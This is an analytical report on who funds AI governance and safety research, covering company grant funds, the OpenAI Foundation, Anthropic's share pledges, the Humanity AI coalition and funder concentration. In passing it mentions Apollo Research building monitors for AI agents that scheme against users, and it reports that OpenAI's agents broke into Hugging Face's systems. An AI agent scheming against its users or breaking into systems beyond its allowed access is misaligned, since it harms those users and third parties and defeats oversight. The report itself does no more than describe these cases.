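The conclusion is much closer to the truth for researchers who study discrimination, privacy or labour. Among the funders here, their best opportunity has been SFF's Fairness Track, which supplied all of the $170,000 that SFF recommended for a responsible AI lab at Cornell in 2025. The track's Recommenders directed $1.8 million that year, about 5% of the round and less than SFF had expected. In 2026 they directed $8 million, or 13%.

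## Grant funds and foundations created by AI companies

AI companies began funding outside safety research on a noticeable scale in late 2023, with two programmes of about $10 million each. Three years later, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had assets of $167 billion, and Anthropic's founders and staff had promised a large part of their shares to charity. Very little of this wealth had visibly reached governance researchers by December 2026, and almost all of it depends on what investors think AI companies are worth.

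### The two funds of 2023

The first programme was the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023. The Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) paid into it, as did Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Company money therefore makes up only part of the total of "over $10 million".

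The Meridian Institute, an organisation outside the companies, managed the fund at first. The second round of grants, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, an average of at least $450,000 each. So about half of the money announced in 2023 went to researchers well over a year later.

That round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and most of the projects are technical. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The project closest to the study of institutions is at the University of Toronto, where researchers are examining how sanctions regulate a group of language models. Two of the other winners, SecureBio and FAR.AI, also work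 on the European Commission's weapons contract. Nobody in this round was paid to study laws or international agreements, though the evaluations could count as technical AI governance.

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, the fund's original outside manager, announced that it was closing down, and the Forum, the industry's own association, took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security.

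OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023 and controlled them from the start. The grants were named after OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. With support from Eric Schmidt, OpenAI offered $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, non-profits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. All of the funding was for technical research, on subjects including interpretability and methods for supervising stronger models with weaker ones.

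Applications closed in February 2024. Three months later, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, whose two leaders had just left. Grantees could still continue their projects, which extended the team's research agenda.

According to Business Today (2026), OpenAI later contributed to the British institute's Alignment Project through Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that administers the grant. OpenAI argued that companies like itself are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore a wider range of ideas. That division of labour is sensible for alignment research, but it gives no particular reason to fund governance research, which depends less on access to a model than on independence from its developer.

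### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company under non-profit control. The Foundation received about 26% of the company and can appoint the company's board (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Its wealth therefore does not come from Good Ventures, although Open Philanthropy was an early donor to OpenAI.

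Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

The OpenAI Foundation has given much more since. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which also draws on the New York Times, reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion equals 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is not subject to the American rule that generally requires private foundations to distribute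 about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case.

Most of the programmes it has announced have nothing to do with AI governance:

| Programme | Amount announced | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| First life sciences grants | $100M | Using AI against diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125M | Scientific datasets for medical research |
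| AI Resilience | Over $130M, in the process of approval when announced | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Economic Futures | Initial commitment of $250M | AI's effects on work, income and public finances |
| 2026 People-First AI Fund | $50M | 163 community non-profits |

The five amounts total about $655 million, but this can't be compared directly with the $1 billion because the list leaves out smaller programmes and the Foundation may not yet have divided the whole $250 million into grants. The health figures are more certain. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes grants to a first group of non-profits and universities, including one for open data on how the body absorbs drugs. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 recipients of the community grants, which support local services, arts and journalism.

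AI Resilience is the programme that a tally of AI safety funding would normally include. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba set out its purpose in *Resilience in the age of AI*. OpenAI's early team had thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, but Zaremba now treats alignment as one part of a larger task. He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires and circuit breakers, but also through independent testing bodies and an industry code.

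The programme leans more towards technology than governance research, even though the testing bodies and codes in that comparison are institutions. Its biosecurity work covers protective equipment, air cleaning and the detection of outbreaks, and its cybersecurity work aims to protect organisations that cannot afford good defences. The best openings for governance researchers are in the other two areas, model safety and young people. Under model safety, Zaremba wants public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy models safely, and independent institutions to evaluate the models. The work on young people is supposed to produce evidence for safety standards and for schools' decisions about AI. The Foundation has not said how it divides the $130 million among the four areas, so outsiders cannot calculate the governance share.

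Economic Futures is closer to policy research, and its budget is larger. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, calls for better measurement of AI's effects on jobs and wages, support for workers who lose out, and detailed designs for new economic institutions. Its examples include shifting taxes from labour to capital, taxing windfall profits, and creating public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska. Tax rates might also adjust automatically when labour's share of income falls. Working out how such a rule would operate, who would administer it, and how companies might avoid it falls within a broad definition of AI governance research.

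Much of the $250 million will go to things other than governance research, such as pilot schemes for displaced workers. If a tenth of it, which is only a guess, paid for research on taxes and institutions, governance researchers would receive $25 million. That is more than the $20.5 million in governance grants traceable to the largest funder since July 2024. The Foundation expected to announce the first Economic Futures projects later in 2026. Until it publishes a full list of awards, the $250 million should count only as a commitment.

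The Foundation has also said it expects to put $25 billion into AI Resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead". It has not given a date or said how much would go to each subject, so the figure cannot be included in any year's total.

### What companies pay for directly

OpenAI also makes policy grants from the company itself. In April 2026 it published a set of economic proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and invited outsiders to apply for grants to work on them. More than 400 people and organisations applied. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the 14 winning projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, for six months of work.

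The recipients are unusually varied for this field. According to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026), they come from across the American political spectrum and from Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. Judging by their summaries, seven of the projects concern economic policy. For instance, the Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the sources of government revenue, and the Centre for European Policy Studies will study who gains from higher productivity in Europe. Three concern safety or national security. One, at the Institute for Security and Technology, will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control and work out when a company should alert the government. The other four mostly develop or test uses of AI, including one in Brazil's public hospitals.

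This is governance research, and most of the winners are outside the small group of institutes that depend on Coefficient Giving. But the average cash award would barely pay for one think tank researcher for a year.

Anthropic has made a much larger commitment on a similar subject, promising $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market. "Address" could include direct help for workers, so economists and policy researchers might receive less than the full amount.

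Other company programmes mainly support technical researchers or ordinary charities. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a growing number of fellowships at the large developers. Anthropic's fellowship gives independent researchers money, mentors and computing power to work on alignment, interpretability and AI security. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Corps, another Anthropic programme, pays fellows to work at non-profits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Anthropic's models. The host grants do not pay for research on how society should govern AI, though charities may benefit a great deal from learning to use it.

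Some companies give credits for their own services instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Suggested projects include filtering dangerous material out of training data and designing safeguards that still work after the model is modified.

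One suggestion useful for policy is to measure how much harm a newly released model makes possible beyond what people could already do. A regulator would want that number before restricting a release. But the credits, like Amazon's for the Alignment Project, pay only for computing, and they cost the company less than $50,000 if it prices the service above its running costs. A tally should therefore list them separately from cash.

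### Anthropic's pledges and its employees' giving

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The charitable money connected with it comes from three groups, which headlines tend not to distinguish.

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The listing price values the company at $1.5 trillion, which makes 5% worth $75 billion. If the baseline were also $1.5 trillion and the company grew to $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth about $158 billion, more than double the original amount.

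The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a conventional charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It named AI's effects on workers as one issue the fund might address, while safety and interpretability research will stay within Anthropic. As of 21 October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

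Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued this at $112 billion at the listing price, or about 7.5% of the company.

Employees make up the third group. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the listing, and roughly half take part in its donation-matching scheme. Early staff could have each share they donated matched with three from the company, so an employee who gave $1 million in stock could direct $4 million to charity. EconoTimes reported that all pledges, including the new fund, come to roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. Subtracting the fund's 5% and the co-founders' 7.5% leaves about 7.5%, or $110 billion, for employees and the matching shares. That remainder is inferred from rounded figures, but it suggests that staff could eventually direct about as much money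 as the co-founders.

| Source | Value of the stake or pledge | Grants announced so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B at the end of 2025 | $1B approved over eight months of 2026, several hundred million paid |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75B at the listing price | None at its announcement |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112B at the listing price | No published total |
| Anthropic's employees and matching shares | Perhaps $110B at the listing price | No published total |

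The middle column shouldn't be added to a year's research funding, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, a gift may take years to reach a working charity, because Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds. Donors to these charitable accounts give up the money and take the tax deduction immediately, then recommend grants from the account later.

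Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense related to charitable giving. Such an expense measures what a promise or gift of shares costs stockholders. A think tank cannot spend that value until somebody sells the shares and makes a grant.

The money may go to causes other than AI governance. The charities preparing for it include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

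### Many donors, one kind of asset

Employee giving could make AI governance funding look very diverse even if many donors are exposed to the same company's shares. If 2,650 employees, half of Anthropic's staff, each gave the same amount to governance research, the HHI for their donations would be about 4, but a fall in Anthropic's share price could affect all of them at once.

The older funders also have some financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic's first large investment round, $124 million in 2021, included money from Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Dustin Moskovitz was also an early investor. If Tallinn and Macroscopic kept their shares, Anthropic's success partly explains the growth in their giving. Eric Schmidt's fortune comes from Google, which is both an advertising business and a leading AI developer.

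A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The spokesperson did not disclose the size of the stake or name the non-profit, which may or may not be Good Ventures. The public evidence therefore does not show how far the budget of Good Ventures, the largest funder, depends on Anthropic shares. Most of Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI.

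Suppose five donors each give $20 million a year to governance research. Four hold 90% of their wealth in AI companies, and the fifth holds none. AI valuations then fall by 60%, and each donor cuts giving in proportion to their loss. The four lose 54% of their wealth (90% of 60%), so each now gives $9.2 million.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four donors with AI wealth | $20.0M | $9.2M |
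| The fifth donor | $20.0M | $20.0M |
| Total funding | $100.0M | $56.8M |
| HHI by donor | 2,000 | about 2,290 |

The field loses 43% of its money, but the HHI barely changes and still suggests a healthy variety of funders. If the donors' fortunes had been unrelated and only one donor had suffered the same loss, the total would have dropped by 11%. Treating the four exposed donors as a single source would give an HHI of 6,800 before the loss, which would have been a much better warning.

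Institutes that cap Good Ventures' share of their income could lose even more.

The example probably exaggerates how quickly grants would fall, because these donors are spending only a small share of their assets. If OpenAI's value halved, $1 billion in grants would rise from 0.6% to 1.2% of the Foundation's assets, which it could easily afford. A pledge of shares is more exposed, since the same fall at Anthropic would cut the co-founders' promise from $112 billion to $56 billion before they had given most of it away. The FTX Future Fund is the extreme precedent, but Anthropic and OpenAI have large, real businesses, and a fall in their share prices would be unlike the discovery of a fraud.

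This dependence may also have a benefit. AI companies are likely to be worth most when their systems are improving quickly and spreading through the economy, which is also when society most needs to know how to govern them. Mission hedging means deliberately buying assets that gain value as the problem gets worse, and a philanthropist worried about AI could reasonably hold AI shares for that reason.

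The hedge would fail if a serious accident frightened investors and drove valuations down just as demand for independent investigation rose. Stan (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worrying that money for such scrutiny increasingly depends on the market value of the companies that need scrutinising. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. A law that reduced AI companies' expected profits could have a similar effect to an accident, since it would also shrink the fortunes of the people paying researchers to study it.

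The same article reports the largest forecast of philanthropy from AI wealth, which Berger made in the September 2026 interview with Smith. He projected about $40 billion a year in new American giving, equal to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. He presented this as the output of a model, not as pledged money, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. Pollard cites a similar estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who projected at least $37 billion a year based on the valuations of leading AI companies.

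Anthropic's listing has met part of Berger's condition, but reaching $40 billion a year also depends on share prices holding up and donors keeping their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors will feel more urgency than earlier generations of the rich, though he finds that few technology executives have given away most of their wealth. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, says that giving away large sums well takes people and preparation.

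Still, even a small fraction of these amounts would transform AI governance. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Berger does not expect his organisation to dominate, and told an audience in July that there was plenty of room for other organisations and approaches. But Pollard also describes Coefficient Giving as especially well placed to help the new donors, so some of them may choose from the same adviser's suggestions.

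### Companies and research on their own regulation

The obvious objection to company funding is that it lets companies pay for research on the rules that will bind them. A company can gain from this without demanding favourable conclusions. For example, it can fund economists to study how to share the benefits of AI and leave nobody studying whether the company should be allowed to release its next model.

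OpenAI's policy grants give some support to that worry. The company published them under the heading of global affairs, the department that represents it to governments. In its application instructions, OpenAI required applicants to name the proposal in its policy document that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Critics of the document could therefore apply, but even those who thought it had missed the main problem would have had to start from one of its ideas. None of the 14 projects is mainly about licensing AI developers, making them liable for harm, or requiring outside audits.

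OpenAI also used $1 million in cash awards to get more than 400 people and organisations to draft proposals responding to its own ideas. Most applicants received no money, so the call may have directed more attention to those ideas than the size of the awards suggests.

There is no evidence yet that the money has changed anyone's conclusions. The projects will not report until 2027, and large think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute are unlikely to change their views for an award of this size. The projects also address several economic questions that Coefficient Giving's governance programme largely left aside. A study of taxation after widespread automation can be good research even if the company funding it would rather discuss taxes than liability.

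The usual remedy is arm's-length selection, in which a company provides the money and someone without a stake in its products chooses the grants. The Alignment Project comes fairly close to this, because a government institute ran the reviews and a separate non-profit administers OpenAI's contribution, but the project let its funding partners score applications by their own criteria. At the AI Safety Fund, the separation lasted only until the outside manager closed and the companies' own association took over.

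The OpenAI Foundation is less independent of its source of funds. Zaremba helped found OpenAI, which supplies the Foundation's wealth, and the Foundation's assets would lose value if its grantees persuaded governments to restrict OpenAI severely. The Foundation may still fund excellent critics. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board, according to its own announcement. A strict test would be whether it funds work on limits that would cost OpenAI a lot of money. The same test applies to Anthropic's new fund, even though the fund bans lobbying, because a think tank can write a paper on AI regulation without lobbying.

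Tallinn is the best example of an AI investor whose giving could reduce the value of AI companies. He led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, yet his giving supports off-switches, speed limits and MIRI's campaign for a halt to superintelligence. A donor's financial interest is therefore not enough to predict what he will fund, at least when he is an individual who already has far more money than he needs.

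Donations from AI company employees may diversify funding more than grants from the companies themselves. An Anthropic engineer who gives through a donor-advised fund can recommend a grant to an institute that Anthropic's management dislikes, and the company's matching shares follow the employee's choice. Thousands of such donors might well support a wider range of policies than one corporate grants team would.

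The engineer may still share the company's general view of AI, and will usually own more of its shares. The source can also be hard to trace, because the public filings of donor-advised funds do not link individual donors to the grants they recommend. This is a problem for institutes that want to avoid industry money, and for funders like Astralis, which refuses contributions from employees of the major AI companies. It will also make future tallies less reliable, since several large grants could come from Anthropic staff without outsiders knowing.

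## Humanity AI and the traditional foundations

America's older foundations came to AI through civil rights, labour, education and the arts. On 14 October 2025, ten of them announced Humanity AI, an initiative that promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say in how AI develops. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

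Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is a member of Humanity AI, so the money does not come from the largest funder. It may also be steadier than gifts from AI fortunes. Ford, for example, has made grants for 90 years and has an endowment of $16 billion, so its budget probably depends much less on AI companies' share prices than Jaan Tallinn's or the OpenAI Foundation's. It is harder to establish how much of the $500 million is new and how much pays for AI governance research.

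### How much of the $500 million is new

Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, or $10 million for each foundation. Most of the money will probably never enter a shared fund. Members must make grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, culture, work and security), according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), but each foundation chooses and funds its own grants, which the coalition calls "aligned grantmaking".

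There is also a pooled fund, managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, that began making grants in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation did not divide the $500 million between the two in its launch announcement, but by December 2026 the coalition had announced only about $18 million in pooled money, less than 4% of the total.

MacArthur has described the whole sum as "new investments". That could mean money the foundations would otherwise have spent on something other than AI, or grants they had not yet made. If a foundation renews a $2 million grant to a think tank that already studies AI, the renewal is a new grant, but the think tank's income stays the same.

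The only other clue to whether the money is new is the wording of an Associated Press story. In the version in the Marietta Times (2025), the partners would "pool new money" in 2026, while in the Chronicle's version they would "pool their money". Even the first wording describes only the pooled part of the funding.

The MacArthur Foundation's own grants are the best available guide to the rest. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight recipients. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, received $2 million for its work on national security, and the Brookings Institution received $2 million to help decision-makers understand AI and write policy for it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million, partly for research on measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers. These three grants make up half of the money, and most people would call them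 governance research.

Another $3 million mainly funds a global forum at the London School of Economics and a series of international dialogues at New America. The remaining $2 million supports journalism, civic engagement and AI infrastructure for civil society.

MacArthur's $10 million and the $18 million in the pool total $28 million. The ten foundations would have committed about $115 million by December 2026 if they committed money at an even pace. Other members' own grants probably make up some of the difference, but the coalition does not appear to publish a running total.

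### The first pooled grants

Humanity AI awarded $8 million from the pooled fund in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations with $500,000 each. The other $3 million is for AI Civics, a new programme that the research institute Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. The announcement mentions 12 grantees, presumably these two and the other ten.

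AI Civics is about how communities can have a say in how people create and use AI, and it will start with gatherings in libraries across the country. The table sorts this grant and the ten others by the purposes the coalition gave for them.

| Main purpose | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and policy analysis | AI Now Institute, Council on Foreign Relations, Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, Partnership on AI | $2.0M | 25% |
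| Advocacy | Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, TechEquity | $1.5M | 19% |
| Arts | Kinfolk Tech | $0.5M | 6% |
| Training and public education | AI Civics, Pulitzer Center, Student Defense | $4.0M | 50% |

The Pulitzer Center is in the last row because its grant helps journalists report on AI, and Student Defense is there because it will write guidance for colleges adopting AI. Some other choices are debatable. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* groups AI Now with the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity as organisations that turn communities' needs into regulation. Moving AI Now to advocacy would cut the research total to $1.5 million. On the other hand, Data & Society may do some research as part of AI Civics.

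Siegel would not regard a low research share as a failing, since it wrote that the aim was to shift power towards the public and that these "aren't grants for thought pieces". For governance researchers, though, the round was small. Good Ventures' 2025 grant to one think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was larger than all the pooled awards combined.

### The open call

The coalition announced its first open call, worth $10 million, on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). It had not named any winners by early December.

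Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the coalition could make anywhere from ten awards to more than 100. It will pay grants upfront where feasible, which suits small organisations much better than the payment in arrears that Britain's AI Security Institute usually makes.

The subject matter is less promising for governance researchers. The call covers education, work and culture, but leaves out democracy and security, which are closer to what most AI policy institutes do. It also excludes projects that are mainly research and do not advance "community leadership and action". The people most affected by AI have to set each project's goals. For instance, teachers could hold an assembly to write AI guidelines for their schools, or workers could organise around enforceable standards for AI in the workplace.

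Some research could fit within those limits. The coalition wants audits that check whether AI systems work as intended, and evaluations designed around communities that developers have overlooked. But a law professor could not get money here to study liability unless the study was part of a community's own campaign.

Later rounds may look different, since the coalition hired its first executive director, Beth Goldberg, only in July 2026 (Omidyar Network, *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026). She had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free public-interest technology.

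### What happened to the $200 million of 2023

Humanity AI followed a similar coalition of ten foundations, which on 1 November 2023 announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, in support of priorities that Vice President Kamala Harris had set out. Six of the ten later joined Humanity AI: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The other four were Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

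The $200 million was not a new fund, though it is easy to mistake for one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed it among new grant awards. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) also described it as money the members were going to invest.

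Other members described the $200 million as already in use. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023) says the foundations were "already investing" more than $200 million, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they have invested $200 million in the field. Beasley's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (2023) reports that the foundations had not said how much more they would give.

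The foundations most likely reached their total by adding up grants they had already made or promised. Their announcements don't list individual grants or specify which years or kinds of work the total covers, so outsiders can't establish how much the foundations had paid by then, or whether they gave more afterwards. In the joint statement, Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the foundations promised a meeting in 2024 to "take stock of progress", but no public accounting seems to have followed.

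The $200 million should not be counted as new giving for 2023 or any later year. It also should not be added to Humanity AI's $500 million, because the six foundations that belong to both coalitions may have included some of the same long-running grants in both figures. The announcement is still useful evidence that these foundations were funding a good deal of work on AI by 2023. They look like new entrants mainly because tallies of AI safety funding had left them out.

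### Where the foundations and the safety funders meet

Humanity AI's five subjects overlap only partly with those of the funders who worry most about advanced AI.

| Humanity AI's subject | What the coalition wants | Nearest interest among safety funders |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and economy | AI that improves jobs and does not replace workers | Coefficient Giving's call on AI, health and economic outcomes |
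| Democracy | Accountable use of AI, trustworthy information, free expression | Preventing a few people from gaining unchecked power |
| Education | AI in schools that serves students | Very little |
| Humanities and culture | Protection of artists' work from theft | Very little |
| Security | Safe AI in sectors such as energy, and in cars and lending | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of human control |

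Traditional foundations and safety funders use "security" to mean very different things. MacArthur's examples were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, while safety funders think first of dangers such as biological weapons. A keyword search of grant titles would group these together.

The subjects that Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving fund are closest on the economy. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call included policy research on economic outcomes in a world transformed by AI. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists the call with grants from under $100,000 to $10 million. Humanity AI emphasizes workers' power over the technology, while Coefficient Giving was mainly interested in the global poor, so an economist applying to both might have to write rather different proposals.

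The Packard Foundation has done the most to fund both kinds of work. It contributed to the AI Safety Fund in 2023 and belongs to Humanity AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two one-year grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The dialogues bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI's risks.

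Packard filed the first grant under special initiatives and the second under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". So at least one traditional foundation has funded AI safety through a programme on democracy and rights. But the two grants together are smaller than one of Humanity AI's standard awards, and the second was half the size of the first.

MacArthur's grants for national security and geopolitics are also close to the work that safety funders support. The Astralis Foundation argues that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it, and New America's dialogues on shared AI challenges could explore a similar idea. Safety funders and traditional foundations both pay for journalism too. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement that is funding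 coverage of AI. The Pulitzer Center received $1.5 million from MacArthur and the pooled fund combined.

Some of the organisations they support could work together politically. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as well as from the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. But signing a declaration takes little effort, and it doesn't mean that a safety funder would pay for a union's research on AI at work.

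### What counts as AI governance research

If AI governance includes research on labour, rights and discrimination, the field was never as concentrated as it appears in AI safety tallies. The foundations' money hardly changes the largest funder's share, however, if only research on advanced AI counts. There are serious reasons for using either definition.

The broad definition follows from the ordinary meaning of governance. A law on whether an employer may let software decide whom to fire steers how people use AI, just as a licence for the most capable models would steer how companies build it. MacArthur described the 2023 initiative as "focused on AI governance", so critics of the safety funders did not invent the broad usage afterwards.

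Its supporters also point to harms that people already suffer. Laleh Ispahani of the Open Society Foundations cited racially biased "risk scoring" tools that needlessly keep people in prison and deepfake videos that erode trust in democracy. Researchers can study such cases directly, whereas research on a future catastrophe relies much more on forecasts and models. A count that leaves out these cases can make it seem that only people paid by Open Philanthropy were working on AI governance.

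Timnit Gebru, founder of DAIR, one of the pooled fund's grantees, went further in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She argued that technology leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing their faults, and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. If she is right, a tally limited to advanced AI reflects a view of the problem that suits the companies.

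Her point about liability is strong, and it holds however capable the systems become, but it is a weaker argument against the safety funders' whole agenda. A company may benefit from talk of superintelligence even if the danger is real, and some safety funders, including Tallinn, also want liability laws.

The case for the narrow definition is that a researcher who loses a grant can replace it only with money available for the same kind of work. Someone who studies how to verify a treaty on computing power can't replace Coefficient Giving's money with a grant for teachers or artists. For that person, the field's concentration depends only on the funders who might fund such research. The same reasoning supports narrow tallies such as Stephen McAleese's.

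Safety funders also think that the stakes justify a separate count. If advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether the few people working to prevent one all depend on the same donor, and a large total for other AI problems would hide that dependence. It is also hard to limit what a broad definition includes. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. A broad definition could include this as philanthropy concerned with AI and the public good, even though the money mostly pays for building software.

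Both sides tend to argue about a project's subject, but the kind of work matters just as much. Ford's announcement describes the Center for Democracy and Technology's $500,000 grant as money for civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the same grant as support for "robust AI governance solutions". Someone sorting grants by subject might or might not count it as AI governance, depending on which announcement they read, but both make clear that it pays for advocacy.

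The case for counting every AI subject is stronger, because rules about AI in hiring, policing and schools are plainly rules about AI. But campaigns, library events and art are not research, whatever their subject. A count of research on any AI subject would include about $2 million of the first pooled round and $5 million of MacArthur's own grants, or about $7 million out of $18 million. A count limited to advanced AI would include Packard's $450,000 and perhaps part of the money for national security and geopolitics.

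## The largest funder's share under different ways of counting

By the fullest public tally, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied about 72% of AI safety funding in 2025. If every funder's plans for 2026 go ahead, the pair's share will fall to about 54%. In Stephen McAleese's older tally, their share was 57% in 2023 and 79% in 2024. The two tallies count different things, so the steep rise and later fall across these four figures may not reflect a real change in concentration. Neither tally isolates governance research.

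The table covers both new and old funders. "Committed" means a funder had awarded or promised the money, "paid" means recipients had received it, and "forecast" means the figure is a plan or an estimate for a year that has not ended. A dash means there is no figure, not that the amount was zero. Most of the figures for 2023 and 2024 are McAleese's. The figures for 2025 and 2026, from the largest funder down to the small funders, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* as updated on 1 November 2026.

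| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest funder | $46M committed | $63.6M committed | $409M committed | $1,000M forecast |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $30M committed | $13.2M committed | $35M committed | $64M committed |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and its successor | $4.3M committed | $4M committed | $1.2M committed | $4M forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety only | – | – | $0 | $250M forecast |
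| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | $60M committed | $200M forecast |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | – | $30M committed | $100M forecast |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | $100M forecast |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | $0 | $45M forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | $15M committed | $40M forecast |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | $10M committed | $20M forecast |
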